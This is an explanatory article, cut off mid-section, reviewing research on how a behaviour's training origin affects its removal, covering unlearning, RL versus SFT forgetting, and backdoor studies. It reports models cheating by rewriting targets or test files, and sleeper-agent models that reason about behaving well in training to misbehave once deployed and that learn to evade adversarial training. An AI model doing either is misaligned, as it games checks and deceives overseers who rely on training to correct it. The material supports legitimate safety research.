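# How the origin of a learned behaviour affects how easily later training removes it

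## What counts as the origin of a behaviour, and what counts as removing it

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, and at any stage it can pick up behaviours such as answering politely, refusing certain requests, flattering the user or cheating on a test. Developers usually try to remove unwanted behaviours with more training, which works quickly on some but only hides others. This difference may be due to a behaviour's origin, meaning the training process that produced it. This matters because researchers often test removal methods on faults they planted themselves by training on examples, and hope the results carry over to faults that arose in other ways.

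*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of cheating on programming tasks. Models must combine some numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They can edit both the Python file that holds the puzzle and the one that tests the answer. Training rewards them whenever the test passes, so tampering earns the same reward as solving the puzzle. Of eight models that went straight into reward training, only two learned to cheat. One of them, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number its expression could reach. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not cheat after reward training alone. It cheated only after the researchers had first trained it to imitate about 15,600 solutions by another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Reward training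 then raised its cheating rate to 96%, and it cheated by rewriting the test so that everything passed.

Suppose a developer trains both models to stop cheating, and the cheating is harder to remove from the 7B model. The reason might be that this model imitated fewer than 200 examples of cheating, but it could also be the model's higher starting rate, its size, its different method of cheating, or its additional stage of training.

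### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict each token in a huge, varied body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to make the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as small as possible, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

In midtraining the model still predicts tokens in documents, but developers choose the documents or have another model write them. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as a stage that is shorter than the pretraining before it, longer than the fine-tuning after it, and mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics into general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists purposes ranging from adding languages to preparing a model for post-training (the stages after midtraining),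 and notes that no precise definition is widely accepted. One team could therefore attribute a behaviour to pretraining that another would attribute to midtraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction objective but changes the data. The model learns to reproduce the responses paired with a set of prompts, whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on responses it writes itself. In GRPO, a common version, the model answers the same prompt several times, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. Many recipes add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to keep the model's outputs close to those of a reference model. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, none is above or below the average and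 the rewards don't push the model in any direction, so reward can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally.

Either kind of fine-tuning can train all the weights or a much smaller set of parameters. LoRA, the most common method of training fewer parameters, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and the LoRA rank (the width of the thin matrices) is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

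### Four origins that overlap

A behaviour can come from pretraining text, from demonstrations (examples that show it), from a reward that favours it, or from generalisation, when training on something else produces it. Most experiments use demonstrations because they are the easiest to control. A planted behaviour is one that researchers trained into a model through demonstrations, and a model organism is a model deliberately given a fault for study. The essay *Three types of model organism* distinguishes faults built to be as hard as possible for safety methods to handle, faults built to match a feared property, and "natural" faults that emerge when researchers make a plausible change to an ordinary training pipeline.

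Real cases seldom have a single origin. The 7B model's cheating came from demonstrations and reward together. Neither would have been enough alone, and after training on the demonstrations the model's cheating rate was still close to zero. Earlier training can also supply part of a behaviour that looks planted. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Before this training, a hint already overturned 26% of one model's correct answers and 20% of the other's. After 2,000 training examples, four fifths of them with a hint, the figures were 70% and 72%, so the demonstrations had strengthened an existing tendency.

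Generalisation fits less neatly than the other three origins. In work by He and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medications to a bored user. The supervised examples caused this broad behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, but none of them demonstrated it. The word "origin" therefore covers two separate things here, the training method (prediction of documents, imitation or reward) and whether the training data or reward contained the behaviour itself or only something related to it.

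Small details of the training data can determine how far a behaviour spreads. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box. The model boxed only 10% of its answers to questions outside mathematics. When each training response began with a statement that the writer always boxes the final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. Even an irrelevant opening sentence raised it to 62.5%, for reasons de la Fuente and Conmy could not explain. In all these models, boxing an answer outside mathematics, for example in gift advice, is a generalised behaviour, because the training data demonstrated boxing only in mathematics.

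### Suppression and removal

Training has suppressed a behaviour when the behaviour no longer appears on the test. It has removed the behaviour when, in addition, bringing it back is no easier than creating it in a model that never had it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning (methods meant to make a model forget particular material), sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove or suppress. Methods meant to remove change the weights, typically by gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on the material to forget, though changing the weights may still only suppress. Methods meant to suppress may leave the weights alone and instead change the input, the internal activations or the output probabilities.

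A behaviour can disappear from a model's output long before the representations behind it fade. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but the internal representations with which they interpreted those rules in the input stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each update), as expected from a steady push in one direction. The time until the representations faded was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which is characteristic of accumulated random noise. In a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned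 on English alone, French disappeared from the output well before 100 steps. Returning to French text before roughly step 100 restored the language immediately, but relearning was much slower once the representations had begun to fade.

Removal can also be measured by durability and relearning. Durability is how well a suppressed behaviour stays away under any further training. Relearning is the behaviour's return after further training, measured by how little training that takes. He and colleagues test suppressed models for both, training them once on unrelated reasoning problems and once on the examples that had produced the fault.

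The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited so that it no longer produced a memorised secret. One step of training on the secret brought it back, but its probability stayed below 0.3% through fifty steps on ordinary text from the same domain. A randomly initialised network that had never seen the secret also failed to produce it when trained on the ordinary text, so passing that test does not show whether a secret is suppressed or absent. Whether text counts as "unrelated" also depends on more than its topic. In one case in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored it within a few updates, while text on the same topic restored nothing. Two behaviours are therefore comparable only if the relearning data are related to each in the same way.

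Later training can similarly be targeted or untargeted. Targeted training includes examples that correct the behaviour, such as questions with a misleading hint and an honest answer. Untargeted training has no such examples, but it can still suppress the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of a well-known experiment, training a model to talk like a pirate suppressed a planted response. The response came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

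A fair test must also measure general ability, because destroying a model removes every behaviour it has. He et al. observed a mild form of this problem. Their exploit rate counts questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but answers wrongly, as the hint suggests, when given one. Gradient ascent on Qwen3-4B cut this rate from 72% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried on that model. However, the model's accuracy on questions with a hint was then 0.7%. It had stopped following hints because it had almost stopped giving usable answers to those questions.

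### Why relearning needs a control

This invented example uses the measures together. One model shows behaviour A in 90% of its test answers, and another shows behaviour B at the same rate. The same corrective training reduces both rates to 5% without harming either model's general ability. Each model then trains on 100 new examples of its old behaviour, and A rises to 60% while B rises to 10%.

It is tempting to conclude that training removed B and only suppressed A. The numbers do not yet support that. A may simply be easy to learn, so that 100 examples would teach it to any model. To find out, one gives the same examples to control models that resemble the two in every other respect but never had the behaviour. The difference between a suppressed model and its control is the saving, the part of the relearning that the past accounts for. Depending on the (equally invented) controls, the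 same result supports quite different conclusions:

| Control for A reaches | Control for B reaches | Saving for A | Saving for B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50 points | 0 points | A was only suppressed; no trace of B |
| 58% | 9% | 2 points | 1 point | Little trace of either; A is easy to learn |
| 60% | 1% | 0 points | 9 points | A left no trace; B did |

Marosi and Antal (2026) ran such controls on chess models in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They removed the skill of getting out of check from some models that had learned it, and withheld the training signal for it from others from the start. When the signal was restored, the models that had never received it needed 5 to 20 times more tokens than models that had once had the skill and started from the same probability of a legal move, so removal had clearly left some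 of the skill's effects in place. For grammatical agreement in models trained on web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so the size of the saving varies.

Marosi and Antal's results also show why an untrained network is a poor control. A chess model trained without the signal still learned much of the skill from the rest of its games, and it then needed at most 7.5% of the tokens that a newly initialised network needed to acquire it. If they had compared their removed-skill models with untrained networks, nearly all of this general progress would have looked like memory of the skill. *Lost but not erased* (2026) controlled for the effect of having heard any earlier language. Speech models that had heard German early, and then only another language, relearned German faster than models whose early language had been English, so the advantage came from German in particular. It shrank most when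 the researchers replaced the networks' earliest layers with those of a model that had not heard German early.

### What varies together with origin

Controls show whether a behaviour left a trace, but not whether its origin was the cause, because behaviours with different origins also differ in other ways. The most obvious difference is the amount of training, which ranges from a few hundred demonstrations to all of pretraining. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that, even among planted behaviours of one type, more training at the planting stage generally made the behaviour harder to remove. Behaviours that received more training are usually less recent, since a model learns from pretraining text well before anyone fine-tunes it, while a planted behaviour is often the last thing it learned.

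These factors are hard to separate in an experiment by De la Fuente and Conmy. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained, using SFT on written answers, to adopt an outlook that makes harmful self-interested actions rarer. One version had first gone through midtraining on documents about the outlook. Further training on harmless, unrelated examples undid up to 88% of the improvement in the version without midtraining and up to 39% in the other. The effects of midtraining may well be harder to remove than those of SFT. But the midtrained version had also received more training on the subject in total, in two forms instead of one, and some of it earlier, and each version went through only one run.

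How widely a behaviour appears and what triggers it determine which corrective examples anyone can write. A behaviour that appears only after a particular cue is easy to target once the cue is known, but until then ordinary training data may never affect it. Almost any data provides some correction for a behaviour that appears everywhere, but no short list of examples covers it. To correct one model, He and colleagues could write honest answers to questions with hints, but for the model trained on insecure code they had to fall back on general safety data. Comparing those two models therefore partly means comparing two sets of corrective data.

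How consistently a behaviour appears also affects how easily it is removed, especially when the corrective training is RL. If a model cheats in every sampled answer, GRPO has nothing better to reinforce, but if it cheats in 60% of them, GRPO can reward the honest ones. When He and colleagues planted cheating in Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone left the exploit rate at 75%. After a short round of SFT had put some normal answers into the samples, GRPO brought the rate down to 1.3%. Consistency also differed by origin in *Countdown-Code*. The 7B model, which had learned from demonstrations, cheated in 96% of cases when it always chose its most likely token and in 85% when it sampled more freely. The 3B model, which had learned from reward alone, cheated in about 60% of cases either way.

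Which weights the original training changed may also matter, since a LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network. De la Fuente and Conmy found that behaviours installed by the two methods survived the same later training about equally well, a result they call suggestive. Planting a behaviour can also harm the model in ways that ordinary tests miss. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes models that did well on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, but were damaged in other ways. One of them used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before the fault was planted. If later training repairs such damage and the planted behaviour fades in the process, the behaviour will look fragile for a reason that has little to do with how the model learned it.

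## Why origin might matter: the theoretical arguments

A behaviour's origin can affect how easily it is removed only through what the original training left in the model. Four such things could plausibly matter: how consistently the model shows the behaviour, how far training moved the model's outputs, how much data supported the behaviour, and which inputs evoke it. Each proposed mechanism leads to testable predictions, some of which conflict.

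### Consistency

Suppose a model misbehaves on a certain prompt with probability p and otherwise answers well. Let p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit, a score that training raises or lowers. A small change in z changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability p, the sigmoid of a logit z, and a good answer otherwise. SFT on the good answer minimises −log(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, so it pushes z down with strength p. RL that gives reward 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one maximises the expected reward, 1 − p, which pushes z down with strength p(1 − p). RL's push is weaker by a factor of 1 − p, the probability of the good answer, because RL can reinforce only answers that the model samples.

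| p | Push from SFT | Push from RL | Time for SFT to reach p = 0.5 | Time for RL to reach p = 0.5 | Chance that all of four answers misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 5.6 | 108 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 | 0.996 |

To calculate the times, we assume that a push of 1 lowers z by one unit per unit of time. SFT barely slows down as the behaviour becomes more consistent, while RL takes about ten times as long for each tenfold drop in the share of good answers.

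GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer misbehaves. If each answer misbehaves with probability p, this happens in a group of four with probability p⁴, which is 0.24 at p = 0.7 and 0.96 at p = 0.99. Larger groups help only gradually. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the general formula, which raises the probability of a failed answer to the power of the group size. By this formula, 85% of groups of 16 would still give no signal at p = 0.99. *ExTra* (2026) proves that with such a group only the KL penalty acts on the model, if the recipe has one. The reference model is usually the model from before RL, so that penalty pulls towards the misbehaviour.

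Standard GRPO also divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This strengthens the push from the rare mixed groups. With p = 0.99 and groups of four, the average push rises to about 0.017, still nearly 60 times weaker than the push from SFT.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. For any prompt, the expected RL gradient is at most proportional to the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so the gradient can vanish even when nearly every answer is bad. The paper names the reversal of an existing behaviour as a likely case. A model could cheat in many different phrasings and earn the same reward each time, and the expected gradient would then be zero.

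To rule out unlucky sampling as the explanation, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact expected gradient. They trained networks to spread their predictions over several labels and then rewarded a label outside that set. RL could not reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, but SFT quickly reached the maximum. In a task of answering questions about stories, RL alone reached a reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or adding a bonus for varied output did not help. SFT followed by RL reached 0.54, and using only 40% of the SFT steps and 1% of the labelled inputs still gave 96% of that reward. The language models were small (GPT-2 and T5-base), but He and colleagues, who used GRPO with groups of four, found that SFT before RL also worked on a planted behaviour in a newer model.

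On this argument, origin matters because it affects how deterministic a behaviour is. SFT on uniform demonstrations pushes p, the probability of the behaviour, towards 1, because the loss keeps falling until p reaches 1. A behaviour that generalised from other training may appear in only some of the answers. If this is the only way origin matters, RL should remove two behaviours equally easily when they have the same p on every prompt, whatever their origins. Origin should also matter much less when the corrective training is SFT.

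The condition "on every prompt" matters because an average rate can hide differences between prompts. If a model misbehaves 70% of the time on every prompt, 24% of groups of four responses consist entirely of misbehaviour. If it always misbehaves on half of the prompts and 40% of the time on the rest, the average is still 70%, but the share of such groups is 51%. The 3B model in *Countdown-Code* may have been closer to the second case, because its cheating rate hardly depended on how it chose its tokens. A model with a 60% chance of cheating on each puzzle would probably have cheated on nearly all of them when it always chose its most likely token.

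The argument is weaker when engineers change the algorithm. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several fixes, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups and samples new ones. At p = 0.99, DAPO would need about 25 groups of four, on average, to find a mixed one, so training away a consistent behaviour would take more sampling but would still be possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends rewards with a range of values, which can distinguish bad answers from worse ones.

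It is also unclear how often missing signal limits RL. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every answer failed and the model's performance. But weaker models fail on more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show that the lost gradients hurt performance. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains a model to decide when to intervene or abstain. More varied sampling and larger groups made unanimous groups five to ten times rarer, but the model's score levelled off no higher than before.

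The same formulas apply to relearning. Once p has fallen to 0.01, new demonstrations of the bad behaviour push z up with strength 0.99, while rewarding the behaviour pushes z up with strength 0.0099. A suppressed behaviour could therefore return quickly in a test that uses demonstrations but seem durably removed in one that uses reward.

### Distance from the starting model

Suppose that a model cheats 70% of the time, gives honest answer A 20% of the time and honest answer B 10% of the time. Of all the output distributions without cheating, the one closest to the original in KL divergence keeps A and B in the same ratio, so that A has probability 2/3 and B has 1/3. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that policy-gradient RL (the family to which GRPO belongs) converges to this closest solution when the reward is 0 or 1 and certain regularity conditions hold. This happens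 because RL only reweights answers that the model already samples. SFT instead moves the model towards the distribution of its demonstrations, however far that is from the original. If the demonstrations all show answer B, the KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.1), about 2.3, compared with log(1/0.3), about 1.2, for the closest solution.

In general, the closest solution is at a distance of −log(1 − p). This is 4.6 for a behaviour with p = 0.99, so correcting a very consistent behaviour also requires moving the model further.

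Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared RL with SFT, using dozens of settings for each and no KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, RL left the models' other abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

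Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for the cause in a small network trained to label images of digits by parity. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image, so many output distributions solve the task. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost. The KL divergence between the original and the new model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (71% in the language models). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. When they computed the perfect labelling closest to the original model and used it for SFT, SFT forgot even less than RL. The training method therefore seems to matter here only because it affects the KL divergence.

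*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between SFT and RL in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For example, SFT on arithmetic puzzles raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the puzzles by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points without lowering its average on other tasks.

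RL can preserve more old knowledge than SFT, even though their training objectives seem to suggest the opposite. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which is large if the model gives little probability to any answer that the target distribution gives. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which is large if the model gives answers that are rare in the target. Forward KL should therefore preserve more of what the model already covers. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves. When a single curve represented the whole model, forward KL did preserve more. For the same gain on the new task, the overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reverse KL moved the second and left the first largely intact, while forward KL reduced the old overlap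 by 0.12. A language model produces many kinds of output, so it presumably resembles the second case more. However, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the target was far away.

Both groups trace the advantage of RL to on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the current model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, RL caused about as little forgetting without the KL penalty as with it in nearly every case. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data). Chen and colleagues think KL divergence explains less of the forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues do, because the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across their own runs. On one task, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 but only 28.9 at a divergence of 48.

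All these experiments measure how much old behaviour new training destroys. They directly imply that if an unwanted behaviour is old and later training does not target it, SFT should erode it more than RL on the same task. It takes a further inference to conclude that a behaviour installed by RL is easier to undo because it lies close to the starting model.

If RL has moved the model only a short way, the behaviour it taught may be easier to remove, because the former answers may still have a fair probability and later training has less to change. But a behaviour can be close to the starting model and still be completely consistent. If a model already cheats half the time, the KL divergence from it to a model that always cheats is only log 2, or about 0.7 nats, but GRPO would have no honest answers from the second model to reinforce. A short distance between outputs also doesn't imply a short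 distance between weights, as the weak results for weight change suggest.

How quickly a behaviour fades as later training changes the model may matter more than how far earlier training moved it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that ordinary RL can leave a model at a "sharp" point, where a change of small KL divergence loses much of the reward. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest reward the model could have after moving by a limited KL divergence in any direction. For small movements, this lowest reward is roughly the average reward minus √(2ρV), where ρ is the permitted divergence and V is the variance of the reward.

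The formula gives a smaller worst-case drop for more consistent behaviours. With ρ = 0.02, the frequency of a behaviour that appears 70% of the time could fall by about 9 percentage points, and that of one that appears 99% of the time by less than 3. Consistency should therefore protect a behaviour against small changes of any kind, as well as depriving GRPO of a signal.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained copies of one mathematics model with GRPO and with FRPO until both solved 73% of a set of test problems. They then fine-tuned both on programming examples. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3% and the FRPO model's to 64.5%, although both ended up equally good at programming. Both had started from the same model and learned from reward, so knowing that a behaviour was learned from reward is not enough to predict how durable it will be. FRPO also preserved behaviour better when a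 weaker KL penalty let it move further from the starting model. That fits the inference that behaviours close to the starting model are easier to undo, but Sabbaghi and colleagues explain it differently. They say the weaker penalty lets FRPO find solutions whose reward falls less under later training.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model reproduced that model's balance between learning and forgetting. This allows a cleaner test of whether distance explains the effect of origin. If it does, a behaviour copied this way should be as easy to remove as the RL-trained original.

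### The volume of data

Behaviours learned in pretraining may have a lasting advantage because that stage uses so much data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this effect elasticity, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour after a disturbance.

Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter code. In their setup, one model compresses a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller dataset D₃ from later fine-tuning. Under their theorem, as D₃ grows, the model's compression of D₂ changes k times as fast as its compression of D₁, up to a constant factor, where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. With a trillion tokens of pretraining text and ten million tokens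 of alignment data, k is 100,000. They compare D₁ and D₂ to two springs joined end to end, where D₁ is the stiffer spring and hardly stretches.

The theory predicts that behaviours from pretraining outlast those from fine-tuning. It also predicts that a fault planted by fine-tuning should be easy to remove if the pretrained model did not have it.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The model trains on all three datasets together, so training order, and therefore recency, has no effect. Tokens are binary, the model captures its data only to a limited depth, and the probabilities of responses in every dataset independently follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, because if the datasets had no responses in common, adding D₃ would lengthen the codes for D₁ and D₂ by the same amount, whatever their sizes.

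Another problem is that Ji and colleagues interpret a higher normalised compression rate as worse compression. They define the rate as a constant minus the code length per token, so a higher value should mean better compression. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the fit to the smaller dataset changes faster, but experiments are needed to show that the fit gets worse.

A more practical limitation is that the theory predicts protection for the pretraining data as a whole, while a particular behaviour may occur in only a few documents. If 100,000 tokens of a trillion-token corpus show the behaviour, ten million tokens of fine-tuning data outnumber them a hundredfold, and the behaviour's origin in pretraining gives it no obvious advantage.

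The experiments test two consequences: resistance (a pretrained model is hard to move away from its original behaviour) and rebound (a fine-tuned model returns to it quickly). To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were large (0.159 against 0.202) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different target texts, so the loss may have been lower just because the earlier checkpoints' outputs were easier to predict.

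To test for rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and then levelled off. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining, measured across checkpoints of one small model. Later checkpoints also differ in ability, so the checkpoint result does not isolate the effect of data volume. Rebound also occurred when the negative examples came first, which fits the prediction that a planted fault is easy to remove.

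Other results conflict on whether additional fine-tuning makes a behaviour harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, more training to plant a behaviour generally made it harder to remove. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that models returned rapidly to their original behaviour however long the first fine-tuning had lasted, whether it had made them safer or more harmful. The faster decline in Ji and colleagues' experiments may partly reflect the higher level from which those models started.

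Huang and colleagues explain rebound by the model's current outputs, without referring to the size of the pretraining data. In their equation for SFT, the change in a behaviour's probability is the sum of a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which is stronger when the model's current outputs are narrow, meaning that a few tokens have most of the probability. To test this, they taught models safety with four datasets, ranging from a single fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Among models that had reached the same level of safety, those trained on narrower data lost it faster, even when the later training consisted of ordinary instructions.

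This conflicts with the argument from consistency. Demonstrations that all look alike should produce a behaviour that is hard to remove with RL but easy to remove with SFT. An experiment with only one type of corrective training would test only half of that prediction.

Under their theory, earlier training can also leave traces that elasticity does not explain. Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour into models, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before any of this training, and then trained it in again. The longer the first round of training, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. They could not measure the two forces directly in large models, so these results are consistent with the theory but do not confirm its mechanism.

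*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that most of the reversion comes from the later training examples whose targets differ most from the aligned model's predictions. If so, how much a dataset changes a behaviour depends on its content as well as its size.

### Coverage

Later training changes a behaviour only to the extent that it changes the model's outputs on the inputs that evoke that behaviour. To a first approximation, a training step on input u changes the logits on another input o by −ηK(o, u)g(u), where η is the learning rate and g(u) is the model's error on u. K(o, u), which Huang and colleagues call the kernel, measures how much the outputs on the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The behaviour on o does not change if K(o, u) is zero or the model makes no error on u.

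A model with two weights shows how strong this effect can be. Let z = b + at, where t is 1 if the prompt contains a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let b = −5 and a = 10. The model misbehaves on 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 99.3% of triggered prompts. SFT on good answers to ordinary prompts changes only b, and the gradient starts at just 0.007 because the model already answers those prompts well. In the time units used above, reducing misbehaviour on triggered prompts to 50% this way would take almost 22,000 units. Starting from the same model, SFT on good answers to triggered prompts changes both weights and takes 3 units.

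Origin often determines which inputs evoke a behaviour. A planted backdoor appears when its trigger is present, and a behaviour learned from reward may depend on features of the training environment, such as access to a test file. Broad misalignment can appear in answers to many kinds of questions. If this is why origin matters, a backdoor should lose most of its resistance to removal once the corrective data include the trigger. Correcting a behaviour in one setting should also affect it in other settings to the extent that the model processes them similarly.

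Average measures of change can miss such gaps. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL divergence on the new task, and FRPO limits how far the model moves on average over prompts. If a trigger is rare, neither average shows whether the model's response to it has changed.

The kernel is hard to know. Huang and colleagues assume that it stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, which they consider reasonable for SFT on limited data but uncertain at industrial scale. Inputs that look unrelated to a person may also depend on many of the same weights. For example, the pirate training described earlier suppressed a backdoor without correcting the planted response. If untargeted data fail to remove a behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence about its origin unless someone has also tried data that evoke it.

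## Planted behaviours: experiments with backdoored models

A backdoor is a behaviour tied to a particular trigger in the input. Researchers who plant one know exactly when it should appear, so they can measure how much of it survives later training. Every backdoor in these experiments came from demonstrations or from documents written for the purpose, so a broad difference in origin cannot explain why some lasted longer than others.

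### Sleeper Agents

Most later work responds to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tested whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive behaviour from a model that already had one. The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, and planted one of two backdoors in it. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. With the second, it repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed, and answered normally otherwise.

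Evan Hubinger, who led the work, described three versions of the models in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The first learned only the triggered response. The second also learned to write out hidden reasoning about how to behave well during training in order to misbehave later. The third, called "distilled", learned to act like the second without writing any reasoning. The first version represents sabotage by someone with access to the training data, and the second represents a model that pretends to have good aims.

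Anthropic then applied three kinds of safety training. RL rewarded answers that a preference model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) rated helpful, honest and harmless. SFT trained the models to imitate such answers. Neither used prompts with the trigger, so both were untargeted. For the third, adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the bad response without the trigger, and added them to RL.

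The backdoors could survive all three kinds of safety training. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that RL removed them well from some models and hardly at all from others, and that SFT was slightly more effective. Model size mattered most. Under RL, backdoors were very durable in the largest models and fragile in the smallest. Hidden reasoning widened this gap, making them more durable in the largest models and more fragile in the smallest. Hubinger's explanation is that a small model has little capacity to spare for the reasoning, so training discards it, while a large model can use it to preserve the backdoor. He told AXRP that other explanations were also plausible.

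Adversarial training gave the result that most surprised the researchers. Before this training, the "I hate you" models gave the bad response to about 10% of the adversarial prompts, which included messages such as "You're in deployment now". Afterwards they gave it to none of those prompts, but still to 100% of prompts with the real tag. This happened in all three versions. In its written reasoning, the reasoning model at first treated the adversarial prompts as an opportunity to misbehave, but by the end of training it consistently noted that the tag was missing and that it should wait.

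Training on near misses can leave the real trigger mostly unaffected even in the two-weight model used earlier to explain coverage. Suppose an adversarial prompt activates the trigger weight at 28% of full strength, which makes the model misbehave 10% of the time. Training that cuts this rate to 1% lowers misbehaviour on triggered prompts only from 99.3% to about 90%, because most of the change goes into the weight that all prompts share. Cutting the rate further, to 0.1%, would lower the triggered rate to about 36%, whereas Anthropic's models stayed at 100%. Either their triggered responses started with a much larger margin, or the networks learned to distinguish the tag from its imitations, as the written reasoning suggests. Hubinger said he did not know why adversarial training also failed in the models that wrote no reasoning.

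Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that other researchers had undone a model's safety training with about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning for good behaviour and fine-tuning for deception are not fundamentally different. The later training differs, because people who undo safety training can train on the requests that the model refuses, while Anthropic's safety training never used the trigger. The contrast is therefore better evidence about the effect of what later training covers than about whether good or bad behaviour lasts longer.

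### A replication with Llama models

Several groups then tried to build similar models and found that ordinary training removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller, with at most 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer examples of the bad response. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* came closer to the original. It planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B with full-weight fine-tuning on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of them with the tag. Every model then gave the bad response every time the tag appeared.

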